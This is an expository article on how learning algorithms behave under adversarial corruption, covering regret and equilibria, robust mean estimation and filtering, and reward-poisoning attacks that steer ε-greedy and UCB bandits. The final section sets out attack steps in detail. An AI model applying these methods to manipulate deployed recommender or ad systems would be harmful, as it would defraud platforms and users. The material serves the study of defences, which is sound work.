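# Robustness of learning dynamics to adversarial corruption: what convergence guarantees do and do not ensure

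## What can be corrupted, and what it means for learning to converge

Learning dynamics are the sequences of choices that arise when one or more agents repeatedly act, receive feedback and adjust what they do next. For example, a platform may learn which advertisement to show, or two bidding programs may adapt to each other in an auction. Many learning algorithms are proven to converge, meaning that, given enough rounds, the choices approach a best action, a common value or an equilibrium. These proofs usually assume that the feedback is genuine and that every agent runs its assigned algorithm. Corruption is any change to feedback, data or an agent's behaviour that violates a proof's assumptions.

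Researchers in several fields study the problem, mostly separately. In statistics, Peter Huber proposed a model of contaminated samples in 1964. In distributed computing, researchers study agents that fail or lie, which they call Byzantine. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a model for algorithms that learn by trial and error, motivated by click fraud and fake reviews. Researchers in these fields measure corruption in different units and do not all define convergence the same way.

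### Learning in rounds, and regret

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes the usual model. In each of T rounds a learner picks one of k actions, and every action a has some payoff uₜ(a) in round t. Regret is the amount by which the learner falls short of the best fixed action in hindsight:

Reg(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ)

Here aₜ is the action the learner played in round t. An algorithm has "no regret" if Reg(T) is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

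A learner that always plays the action with the best record so far can fail completely. If there are two actions, and in each of T rounds the current leader pays 0 and the other pays 1, the learner earns nothing, although playing either action throughout would have earned about T/2. Hartline shows that every deterministic algorithm has this weakness, because an adversary can work out the next action and set its payoff to zero. The exponential weights algorithm avoids it by choosing actions at random, raising the probability of an action as its past payoffs accumulate. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate, its expected regret (its shortfall against the best single action) is at most 2√(T ln k). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 167, or less than 0.017 a round.

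This bound holds for every sequence of payoffs, including one chosen by a fraudster, but it limits regret only on the payoffs the learner observes. Suppose viewers click on advertisement A in 10% of views and on B in 8%, and a network of bots raises B's recorded rate to 12%. A no-regret learner comes to show B almost always. Its regret per view on the recorded clicks tends to zero, but it keeps losing two genuine clicks per hundred views for as long as the bots keep working.

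For this reason, Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, argue for computing regret from the true rewards alone, while Lykouris and colleagues compute it from the altered ones. The choice matters less when the total falsification is small. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, show that regret on true payoffs and regret on observed payoffs differ by at most twice the total change to the payoffs, because the changes can shift both the learner's total payoff and that of the best fixed action by up to that amount. If the total change grows more slowly than T, the difference between the two regrets per round shrinks to zero. The bots in the example falsify a constant share of views, so the difference does not shrink to zero there.

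Exponential weights in this form needs full feedback, meaning that after each round the learner sees the payoff every action would have given. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took (actions are often called arms in this setting). For example, an advertising platform never finds out whether a viewer would have clicked on an advertisement it did not show. The learner must sometimes try inferior options to learn about them, and its estimates for rarely tried options rest on few observations. This is partly why an attacker can steer standard bandit algorithms with little corruption.

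### From regret to equilibrium

When several learners interact, each learner's payoff depends on what the others do, and the point where they would naturally settle is an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly randomised, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The Nash gap of a set of strategies is the most that any single player could gain by doing so.

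In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, low regret leads to a Nash equilibrium by a short argument. Let the row player use the mixed strategy xₜ in round t and the column player yₜ, and let A be the matrix of payments from column to row, so that row gains xₜᵀAyₜ on average. Write x̄ and ȳ for the two players' average strategies over T rounds and v for the average payment per round. If each player has regret at most R, then:

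- the best fixed strategy against ȳ would have earned the row player at most R/T more than v per round;
- the best fixed strategy against x̄ would have cost the column player at most R/T less than v per round.

Adding the two cancels v and leaves

max over x of xᵀAȳ − min over y of x̄ᵀAy ≤ 2R/T

The left side, known as the duality gap, is the sum of the amounts the two players could gain by switching from x̄ and ȳ to other strategies. Neither player can gain more than this sum, so the average play is a 2R/T-approximate Nash equilibrium. Tsuchiya and colleagues credit the result to Freund and Schapire (1999). With the regret of 167 computed above, the gap after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.033.

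The cancellation works only if both players score the same rounds with the same matrix. If someone falsifies the payoffs the players observe, by a total of C₁ for the first player and C₂ for the second, their true regrets can exceed the observed ones by up to 2C₁ and 2C₂. The bound on the gap then rises to 2(R + C₁ + C₂)/T.

Beyond zero-sum games, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every game in reasonable time, even with two players. Learners can still reach a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. If a mediator drew a combination from this distribution and privately told each player their part, no player who had heard their own instruction would gain by doing something else. A traffic light plays a similar role when it tells one driver to go and the other to stop.

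Swap regret is the notion of regret that corresponds to correlated equilibrium. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) describes it as the most a player could have gained by applying one fixed substitution rule, such as "wherever I played a, play b", to the whole history. If every player's swap regret is at most R, their joint play averaged over the T rounds is within R/T of a correlated equilibrium. Low ordinary regret gives only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players must decide whether to obey before they hear the instruction. This condition is so weak that such an equilibrium can put all its weight on strictly dominated strategies, according to a proof cited in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017). A strictly dominated strategy is worse than some alternative whatever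 the opponents do.

Swap regret also matters against an opponent who tries to exploit the learner without falsifying anything. Hartline reports that such an opponent can gain more against some no-regret algorithms than by openly committing to a fixed strategy. Algorithms with low swap regret prevent this.

### Settling on average and settling in fact

All these links concern averages over time, and play can cycle forever while its average stays constant. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. At the only Nash equilibrium, both players show each side half the time. If the matcher starts to lean towards heads, the opponent shifts towards tails, the matcher follows, the opponent shifts back towards heads, and the cycle repeats.

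Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied continuous-time versions of a large family of algorithms, including exponential weights, in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action. They proved that almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Regret still falls as 1/t, which is faster than is possible in the worst case with discrete rounds. A regret bound therefore cannot show whether play has settled or is cycling.

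Average-iterate convergence means that the players' strategies, averaged over rounds, approach equilibrium, while last-iterate convergence means that the strategies played in each round do. The average is good enough for someone who runs the dynamics on a computer and uses only the resulting strategy. Bidders in a live market need last-iterate convergence because their outcomes depend on the strategies they are currently playing. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that the bound should hold at every round, because otherwise one could run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds, play the average in round T, and call that last-iterate convergence.

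Last-iterate convergence, the stronger property, can take much longer. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that under bandit feedback in zero-sum games, the gap of the average can shrink as 1/√t, but that of the last iterate can shrink no faster than 1/∛t in expectation and 1/∜t with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds at the rate 1/√t and 100 million at 1/∜t. *The Harder Path* (2026) gives the intuition. At equilibrium, one player's mixture can make all the opponent's actions equally good, so as play gets closer to equilibrium, the opponent's payoffs carry less information about which action to prefer. Hait and colleagues recover the 1/√t rate for the last iterate by letting players also observe each other's actions.

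### Three measures of corruption

Consider a platform that records a million advertisement views, with payoff 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. One way to measure fraud is by its total size. Write rₜ(a) for the genuine reward of action a in round t and r̃ₜ(a) for the altered one. Lykouris and colleagues then require

Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C

where C is the corruption budget. Five hundred invented clicks use up 500 units. Lykouris and colleagues also describe bots that search for terms that trigger a rival's advertisement and never click on it, so that the rival looks unpopular. Such a bot spends budget only where a genuine viewer would have clicked. Against an advertisement with a 10% click rate, 5,000 bot views therefore cost about 500 units. The budget puts no limit on timing: all the fraud may fall in the first few hundred views, before the learner has seen much else.

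The contamination fraction ε limits how many observations can be false, but not the size of each error. In Niss and Tewari's version, at most a fraction ε of the rewards recorded for each action may be false at any time. If ε is 0.05, an adversary cannot falsify any reward until the twentieth trial of an action, which rules out the early burst of corruption that a budget permits. How far the false observations can move an average depends on the range of values they can take. If 10 of a restaurant's 200 reviews are fake, they can move its average rating by at most 0.2 on a scale of one to five stars. But if the reviewers report their waiting time in minutes, a single fake entry can move the average by any amount. For realistic values of ε, Niss and Tewari cite studies in which between 2% and 30% of paid online participants gave low-quality answers even after screening.

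More data can dilute a fixed budget of corruption, but not a fixed fraction. Five hundred fake clicks are 0.05% of a million views and 0.005% of ten million. If 5% of the records are false, however, their number grows from 50,000 to 500,000. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that with a constant contaminated share, consistent estimation is impossible and an error floor remains. One can translate roughly between the two measures. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a fraction ε of false observations over T rounds changes the observed payoffs by at most εT in total.

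The remaining measure is f, the number of Byzantine agents. If ten websites pool their click reports and two of them are crooked, f is 2 out of n = 10, however many reports the two invent. Hu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, study both budgets and Byzantine agents in one bandit problem, and they note that Byzantine agents act "as if they had an infinite corruption budget". A Byzantine agent may even send different numbers to different neighbours. This freedom is offset because only a limited set of agents can lie and only the honest agents' regret counts. Hu and colleagues' algorithm requires an upper limit, below one half, on the share of Byzantine neighbours, but it does not require C.

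Corruption can be unintentional. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which studies teams of language models, classifies an agent as Byzantine if it lies or if it follows the protocol but gives wrong answers through error or limited ability. The other agents cannot tell these two cases apart.

### What the adversary sees before it acts

An adversary with the same corruption budget does more damage if it can choose its change after the learner draws an action. Such an adversary is called strong, and one that must commit before the draw is called weak. Lykouris and colleagues study a weak adversary, which knows the probability of each action and sees the genuine rewards, but not which action will be drawn. Bots that inflate clicks on one advertisement, regardless of which one the platform then shows, resemble a weak adversary. Malware on the viewer's device is a strong adversary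 because it can detect which advertisement is displayed before choosing whether to click.

Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why an adversary gains from seeing the learner's action before corrupting the payoff. Many bandit algorithms divide each observed payoff by the probability of the action that produced it, so that rarely tried actions get their due weight. If an action has probability 0.01, a false payoff of 1 enters the estimate as 100. A strong adversary can wait for such an action and use its budget only then. A weak adversary must commit budget before it sees the action, and its false payoff reaches the learner in only about one round in a hundred, which offsets the large weight on average.

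Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) give an equivalent form of the distinction in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, where the adversary plans a change cₜ(a) for every action in advance. The strong measure adds up |cₜ(aₜ)|, the changes to the actions played, while the weak measure adds up maxₐ |cₜ(a)|, the largest planned change in each round. To interpret a bound in terms of C, the reader therefore needs to know which sum C stands for. The difference disappears if the learner is deterministic, because the adversary can predict the action and plan a change for that action alone.

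Similar distinctions exist outside bandit problems. For fixed data sets, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) contrasts Huber's adversary, which can only add false points, with a "strong contamination" adversary, which inspects the sample and then alters points of its choice. For teams of agents, *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies compromised members who secretly replace their own part of a joint plan. The team faces a mathematically different problem depending on whether these members see the plan before they act.

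### Three questions to ask of a convergence guarantee

Corruption raises three separate questions about convergence: whether the process settles, whether it settles at the correct outcome, and how far off it can be. The correct outcome is the one that the uncorrupted data, the true payoffs or the honest agents' goals define. In matching pennies with honest players, the process does not settle, although its average is correct. The platform with the bots settles on the wrong advertisement, and the error is two genuine clicks per hundred views. Error is measured by distance from the true value for an estimate, regret on true payoffs for a single learner, and the Nash gap in the true game for several learners.

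"Correct" here means faithful to honest inputs, and a correct outcome may not be good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) analyses a version in which no-regret learners, with no inputs falsified, converge to mutual defection, the game's Nash equilibrium, and receive a payoff of 1/3 each. The honest outcome can also depend on details of the learning process. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that, in the repeated game, a population of learners with uniform learning rates converges to unconditional defection, while one with varied rates sustains cooperation at nearly the best possible payoffs.

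Corruption can raise the players' combined payoff while leaving one of them worse off. In the game of Kolumbus and colleagues, each player earns 1/3 when the agents learn from honest feedback. If player 1 pays player 2 slightly more than 1/3 each time player 2's agent cooperates, that agent learns to cooperate while player 1's still defects, and the combined payoff rises from 2/3 to 2. An attacker who made player 2's agent see the same bonus, without anyone paying it, would produce the same behaviour and the same combined payoff, but player 1 would get all of it and player 2 nothing.

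## Estimating an average when a fraction of the data is false

The simplest learning process estimates one number and updates the estimate as observations arrive. With uncorrupted data, the running average converges to the true mean, and its typical error after n observations is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation. Robust statistics, the field that grew from Huber's 1964 model, studies how such estimates behave when some observations are false. False observations cause the same difficulty when a server averages updates from many workers or a company fits a model to records of human preferences, but most of that difficulty already appears in a plain average.

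### Contamination models and the breakdown point

In Huber's contamination model, each observation comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution N with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εN

The adversary may choose any N, but only before seeing the honest observations. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a harsher model, called strong contamination, in which the adversary may replace up to εn of the n observations after seeing them all. The adversary can therefore remove honest data, such as the largest values, as well as add false data.

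The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must control to push the estimate arbitrarily far off. Suppose eleven diners report waits of 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 20 minutes. The mean and the median are both 15. If someone changes the 10 to 10,000, the mean jumps to about 923, and a larger false value would move it further, while the median moves only to 16. If the five shortest waits all become 10,000, the median is 20, which an honest diner reported, and a sixth change takes it to 10,000. For n data points, the mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows, and the median has one of about a half.

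A high breakdown point rules out unlimited error, but it does not remove the error floor that a constant share of false data leaves.

### An error floor that more data cannot lower

Take ε = 0.1 and suppose the honest data are normal with variance 1. Let p₋ and p₊ be the normal densities with means −0.14 and +0.14. Scale both by 0.9 and take the larger at every point:

q(x) = max{0.9 p₋(x), 0.9 p₊(x)}

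To the right of zero, p₊ is the larger density, and a fraction Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.556 of its area lies there, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The left side is the mirror image, so the area under q is 0.9 × 2 × 0.556 = 1, and q is a probability density.

If the true mean is −0.14, the honest data contribute 0.9 p₋, and the adversary fills the gap between that curve and q. The gap lies to the right of zero and has area 0.1, exactly the fraction of the data the adversary may corrupt. If the true mean is +0.14, the adversary fills the corresponding gap on the left. The observations follow q in both cases, so no number of them can distinguish the two, and any estimate is at least 0.14 away from one of the two means. Diakonikolas and Kane use this argument to show that the unavoidable error is at least proportional to ε in any number of dimensions.

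The median attains this floor. Suppose the true mean is zero. The adversary does the most harm by putting all its false points far out on one side. As the sample grows, the median then approaches the m for which 0.9Φ(m) = 0.5, so Φ(m) = 0.556 and m = 0.14 again. For general ε, both calculations give Φ(m) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), so no estimator of a normal mean has a smaller worst-case error than the median in large samples. Under strong contamination, the adversary can also remove honest points from the other side, and the condition becomes Φ(m) = 0.5 + ε.

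| Share of false data ε | Floor if false points are only added | Floor if they replace honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.28 |

These figures are in standard deviations. At ε = 0.1 the floor is 0.14, and the typical sampling error of an average of uncorrupted data falls below that after about 50 observations. If the false data keep coming from one fixed distribution, the running median converges, but its limit can be as much as 0.14 from the true value. An adversary who alternates between placing false data above and below the true value, in ever longer phases, can instead keep the median's error drifting between about −0.14 and +0.14 forever, though never much beyond that range.

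The floor also depends on what one knows about the honest data. If one knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ, the data could always be 0, or they could equal σ/√ε a fraction ε of the time and 0 otherwise. The second distribution has a mean of σ√ε, but an adversary who replaces its rare large values with zeros makes it look like the first. No estimator can therefore guarantee an error below half of σ√ε. When one observation in a thousand is false, that is about 0.016σ, compared with 0.0025σ for normal data under the same adversary. Without a limit on σ, the error has no limit either, so every guarantee in this field assumes something about the honest distribution.

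### Why many dimensions make it harder

Now suppose each observation is a list of d measurements, the honest values are independent and normal, and we measure error by Euclidean distance. The obvious estimator takes the median of each coordinate separately. If the true mean is zero and the adversary places its 10% of false points at (1, 1, …, 1), each coordinate's median moves by 0.14. The total error is then 0.14√d, which is 1.4 in 100 dimensions and 2.8 in 400. The ordinary mean moves by only 0.1 in each coordinate, so it does better here than the median, even though the median is considered more robust.

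Discarding distant points does not help, because the false points lie at distance √d from the true mean, which is also the typical distance of a genuine point. Checking each coordinate separately does not help either, because its variance is 0.99, slightly less than the genuine value of 1. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all observations, can also have an error of order ε√d.

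The Tukey median, a generalisation of the median, avoids the factor √d. It picks a point that is reasonably central in the data along every direction, and for normal data its error stays proportional to ε. But it is NP-hard to compute in general, and the straightforward way of matching its accuracy examines a number of directions exponential in d. Huber complained in 1997 that the methods proven to tolerate many false points seemed unusable even on a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns, according to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018).

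### Filtering

Two groups found efficient algorithms in 2016. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), the full account of one group's work, gives the first polynomial-time estimators for normal data with error that does not grow with the dimension. The estimators rely on the fact that false points that shift the mean also add variance. If a fraction ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie on average δ/ε away in that direction, and they add about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. With ε = 0.1, a shift of 1 requires false points about 10 standard deviations out, which add about 10 to a variance that should be 1. So even when false points can't be detected individually, a group that shifts the mean substantially can be detected from the excess variance in some direction.

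For honest data with variance 1 in every direction, the filtering algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the direction in which the points vary most (the top eigenvector of that matrix) and the variance along it.
3. If this variance is below a threshold slightly above 1, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project all points onto that direction, find a distance from the centre beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution would put there, remove those points, and go back to step 1.

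In the example with false points at (1, 1, …, 1) and 400 dimensions, the variance along the diagonal is about 37. The false points are 20 units out on that line, while honest points are rarely beyond 4, so one pass of the filter removes all the false points. A cleverer adversary would move them closer. Anderson and Phillips (2025) report in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* that the published code uses a variance threshold of 1 + 3ε ln(1/ε), which is 1.69 for ε = 0.1. A tight cluster of false points keeps the variance below this threshold only if it lies within about 3 units of the true mean, so it shifts the estimate by at most 0.3. The same limit holds in 100 or 10,000 dimensions, provided the sample is much larger than the dimension. False points scattered in random directions may also survive the filter, but their effects on the mean largely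 cancel.

The algorithm always stops, because every pass removes at least one point. To show that it stops near the truth, Diakonikolas and Kane require the honest sample to be stable, meaning that no matter which fraction ε of it is deleted, the remaining points have a mean within some δ of the true mean and a variance within δ²/ε of 1 in every direction. They prove that if the largest variance in the contaminated sample is at most 1 + λ, its mean is within a constant times (δ + √(ελ)) of the true mean. Stability, together with a bound on how many honest points lie far from the mean, also ensures that fewer than a third of the points removed in any pass are honest, so each pass reduces the fraction of false points in the sample.

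With a number of observations of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, normal data are stable for δ of order ε√log(1/ε), which is also the order of the algorithm's error. If we know only that the variance in every direction is at most σ², a randomised filter achieves an error of O(σ√ε). It removes points at random, with higher probability the further out they lie, so in expectation it removes at least as many false points as honest ones. Ignoring constants, the two errors at ε = 0.01 and σ = 1 are about 0.02 and 0.1. The second matches the lower bound for bounded variance up to a constant factor. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) achieves the same error rates in a single pass without storing the data, using memory roughly proportional to d.

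Another variant lowers the weight of suspicious points instead of deleting them. It seeks weights that minimize the largest variance of the weighted data in any direction, with a cap on each point's weight. This problem is not convex, so a procedure that improves the weights step by step might get stuck at a poor solution. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, analyse four such procedures. One is a form of the exponential weights algorithm, with data points in place of actions. It reduces a point's weight when the point lies far out in the direction of greatest variance. The averaged weights of all four procedures lead to an accurate estimate as long as the fraction of weight to be trimmed, which slightly exceeds ε, stays below one third. They prove a guarantee for the final weights of only one procedure.

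Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt showed earlier that when a third or more of the data is false, the resting points can be arbitrarily far from optimal. Oliveira and colleagues saw the same threshold in numerical experiments with all four procedures. The data still contain enough information for a good estimate when the false fraction is up to one half, so between a third and a half, a reweighting procedure can settle on a bad answer even though a good one exists.

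### What efficient algorithms probably cannot do

For normal data under strong contamination, the best possible error is of order ε, while filtering achieves ε√log(1/ε). Evidence that no efficient algorithm can close this gap comes from the statistical query model, in which an algorithm can access the data only by choosing functions and receiving their averages to limited accuracy. Nearly all known statistical methods, including filtering, fit this description. Diakonikolas and Kane report a proof that no such algorithm can improve on the order of ε√log(1/ε) in polynomial time if the adversary may both add and remove data. If the adversary can only add false points, as in Huber's model, a more elaborate filter reaches order ε efficiently.

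The gap is wider for distributions with moderately heavy tails. If the honest data have bounded fourth moments, the best possible error is of order ε^(3/4), about 0.03 for ε = 0.01, but an efficient algorithm that does not know the covariance generally achieves only √ε, or 0.1. The filter recognises false points by the variance they add, so when the true variance is uncertain, an adversary can add some without being detected. Checking fourth moments directly would close the gap, but Hopkins and Li showed that this check is intractable if the small-set expansion hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, is true. As of November 2026, Oliveira and colleagues still list √ε as the limit for filtering and reweighting when the covariance is unknown. These lower bounds do not rule out every possible algorithm, because they either cover only a broad class of methods or depend on an unproven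 conjecture.

### When half or more of the data is false

As ε approaches one half, the error floor for normal data grows without limit. At one half, an adversary can defeat any estimator by supplying a copy of the honest data centred elsewhere. If only a fraction α = 0.2 of the observations is honest, the adversary can arrange the data in five identical clusters, so no analysis can identify the true one.

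List-decodable learning returns a short list of estimates instead of a single one, and at least one of them must be close to the true average. A list of about 1/α entries is enough. Each plausible estimate needs a cluster around it containing a fraction α of the data, and clusters that lie far apart share few points, so there can be only about 1/α of them. With lists of this length, or any length polynomial in 1/α, the best achievable error is of order √log(1/α) for normal data and 1/√α for data with bounded covariance.

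Filtering removes points far from the centre, so it has to be changed to work here, where the centre is unknown. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a "multi-filter" that can keep several versions of the data. When the points vary too much in some direction and no group is clearly false, it picks a cut-off along that direction and forms two overlapping sets. One contains the points above the cut-off, the other contains the points below it, and both extend somewhat past it. The true mean lies on one side of the cut-off, so at least one set retains nearly all the honest data. The algorithm splits only where the squared sizes of the two sets add up to no more than the squared size of the original, which keeps the number of sets manageable.

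A longer list can contain a more accurate estimate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that, for normal data with known covariance and any chosen distance η, some list of size exp(O(log²(1/α)/η²)) contains an entry within η of the true mean. Ignoring the constant in the exponent, α = 0.2 and η = 0.5 give a list of about 32,000 candidates, and halving η quadruples the exponent. The user still needs other information, such as a few observations from a trusted source, to pick the right entry.

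### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The proof of the error floor relies on an adversary who shapes the false data precisely, which few real sources of error do. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that each false observation comes from a shifted copy of the honest distribution, as when a faulty instrument adds an offset to its readings. The observed data are then the usual noise around a hidden set of centres, most of which coincide with the true mean. Because the shape of the noise is known, one can undo its blurring and find the most common centre. For normal data and many other distributions, the error then tends to zero as the sample grows. The proof of the floor does not apply here because its adversary needs false data entirely on one side of zero, which no mixture of shifted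 normal distributions can produce.

In the other model, the adversary can only remove data. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) studies an adversary that removes each observation with a probability that depends on its value but never exceeds ε. Here too the error can tend to zero, even when ε is above one half. This is possible because removal leaves the density at every point at least 1 − ε times its true level, and far enough out in the tails, the densities of two normal distributions with different means differ by more than that factor.

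But going far below the old floor takes an enormous number of observations. With ε = 0.1, normal distributions whose means differ by 0.01 become distinguishable in this way only about 10.5 standard deviations out, where an uncorrupted observation falls less than once in 10²⁵ draws. For shifted normals, the required sample size grows exponentially in the square of the ratio of the contaminated share to the target error. A lower bound in the statistical query model suggests that efficient algorithms for missing data need still more observations. For normal data, the floor is therefore still a fair guide to what a realistic sample can achieve, though it is no longer a strict limit.

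Planning for the worst also makes practical sense because someone who pools two medical studies, one of which covered a different population, rarely knows what the mismatched data look like. Anderson and Phillips found that on uncorrupted normal data, most robust methods, including their adjusted filter, had about the same error as the ordinary mean. With 10% false data, 500 observations and 500 dimensions, the ordinary mean had an error of 2.47 and the adjusted filter 1.07, compared with about 1 for the uncorrupted data alone. Coordinatewise and geometric medians did worse than the ordinary mean at high levels of corruption, as the calculation above would suggest for the coordinatewise median.

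Without this adjustment, the standard filter had an error of 13.49 in the same test, more than five times the error from not filtering at all. Its threshold assumes far more observations (n) than dimensions (d). With 500 of each, honest data have a largest sample variance of about (1 + √(d/n))² = 4, well above the threshold of 1.69, so the filter keeps deleting observations even when no false ones remain. Anderson and Phillips fixed this by adding the √(d/n) term to the threshold. The original proof is correct, but much modern data, such as the long vectors that represent words or images in neural networks, do not meet its condition on sample size.

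With enough data, the filter performs as the theory predicts. In their 2018 paper on practical robustness, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it on data that was 10% false, in 100 to 400 dimensions, with a thousand observations per dimension. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the honest points' mean, while the errors of the ordinary mean, simple pruning and the geometric median grew with the dimension. The filter again needed some tuning, because a direct implementation of the earlier algorithm had removed no outliers in many realistic cases.

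They also tried a related filter, which estimates covariance, on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. A well-known study had shown that the two main directions of variation in these data reproduce a map of Europe. Adding false points destroyed the map, and filtering largely restored it. But the filter also removed some genuine data points, particularly those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data set contained only four people from Turkey, and a small group that differs from the majority looks much like contamination by the filter's criterion.

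## Steering a bandit algorithm to the wrong choice

A small share of false data does limited harm to a well-chosen estimate of an average, but it can do more harm to a learner that chooses which data to collect. Once an option looks bad, such a learner rarely tries it again, so a few false observations can go uncorrected for the rest of the run. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how an attacker can use this to make two popular algorithms pick a poor option almost every time.

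### How ε-greedy and UCB choose

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Each arm has a fixed average reward that the learner does not know. Pulling an arm yields that average plus random noise with standard deviation σ.

The ε-greedy algorithm picks an arm at random with probability εₜ in round t, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. If εₜ stays constant, the learner wastes a constant share of its rounds and its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T, as *Online Learning* (2018) explains. The usual remedy is to shrink εₜ in proportion to 1/t, so the expected number of random picks is only of order log T.

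UCB, short for upper confidence bound, gives each arm a score and picks the highest. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the score in round t is

average reward so far + 3σ√(log t / N)

where N is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm and log is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With σ = 0.1, after 10,000 rounds, an arm with 10 pulls has a bonus of 0.29 and an arm with 1,000 pulls has one of 0.03. A high score therefore means that the arm has paid well or that the learner has hardly explored it, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that either is a good reason to pull it. The bonus of a neglected arm grows slowly with t, so UCB eventually returns to it.

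With suitable settings, both algorithms have regret of order log T. Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow at least this fast, according to *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002). Since every pull of an inferior arm adds a fixed amount to the regret, a learner with logarithmic regret pulls each inferior arm only about log T times, up to a constant factor. Log T grows slowly, from about 9 for 10,000 rounds to about 16 for ten million.

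### The oracle attack

Jun and colleagues study an attacker who sees each arm the learner pulls and its reward, and may change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to pull one inferior arm, the target, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. They measure the attack by the total size of the changes.

The simplest version, the oracle attack, assumes that the attacker knows the true average rewards. Suppose arm A has an average reward of 1 and arm B, the target, has an average reward of 0. The attacker subtracts 1.2 from the reward whenever the learner pulls A and leaves the rewards from B unchanged. The learner therefore sees the same rewards as in an ordinary bandit problem where A averages −0.2 and B averages 0.

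In this apparent problem, each pull of A adds 0.2 to the regret. If the learner's regret is at most c log T, it pulls A at most 5c log T times. The attacker changes the reward by 1.2 on each of these pulls, so the total corruption is at most 6c log T. The learner pulls B in nearly every round and loses 1 each time, so its true regret is close to T.

The attacker must subtract more from A's rewards than the true gap between the arms. If it subtracts only 0.8, A still looks better than B, so the learner keeps choosing A in almost every round, and the attacker subtracts 0.8 each time without changing that. Jun and colleagues simulated subtracting 0.8 and 1.2 with similar arms, and subtracting 1.2 made the learner choose the target in nearly every round.

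Adding 1.2 to B's rewards would also make B look best, but it would require far more total corruption. A successful attack makes the learner pull B in almost every round, and the attacker would have to add 1.2 each time, for a total of about 1.2T. Adding one large bonus at the start would not reduce this total, because later unaltered rewards dilute the bonus. Keeping B's average 1.2 too high after N pulls takes a total of 1.2N, however the attacker spreads it.

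### Attacking without knowing the true averages

An attacker who does not know the averages can estimate them during the attack. Jun and colleagues' attacker waits until the learner pulls a non-target arm, then subtracts just enough to bring that arm's recorded average down to

target's average so far − 2β(N)

Here N is the number of times the learner has pulled the target arm, and β(N) is a margin of error that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. With high probability, the target's average reward always stays within β(N) of its true value. The average can therefore fall by at most 2β(N) as the learner keeps pulling the target, so it stays above the other arm's recorded average. The ε-greedy algorithm then pulls the target whenever it is not exploring, and the attacker has to alter rewards only when the algorithm explores another arm.

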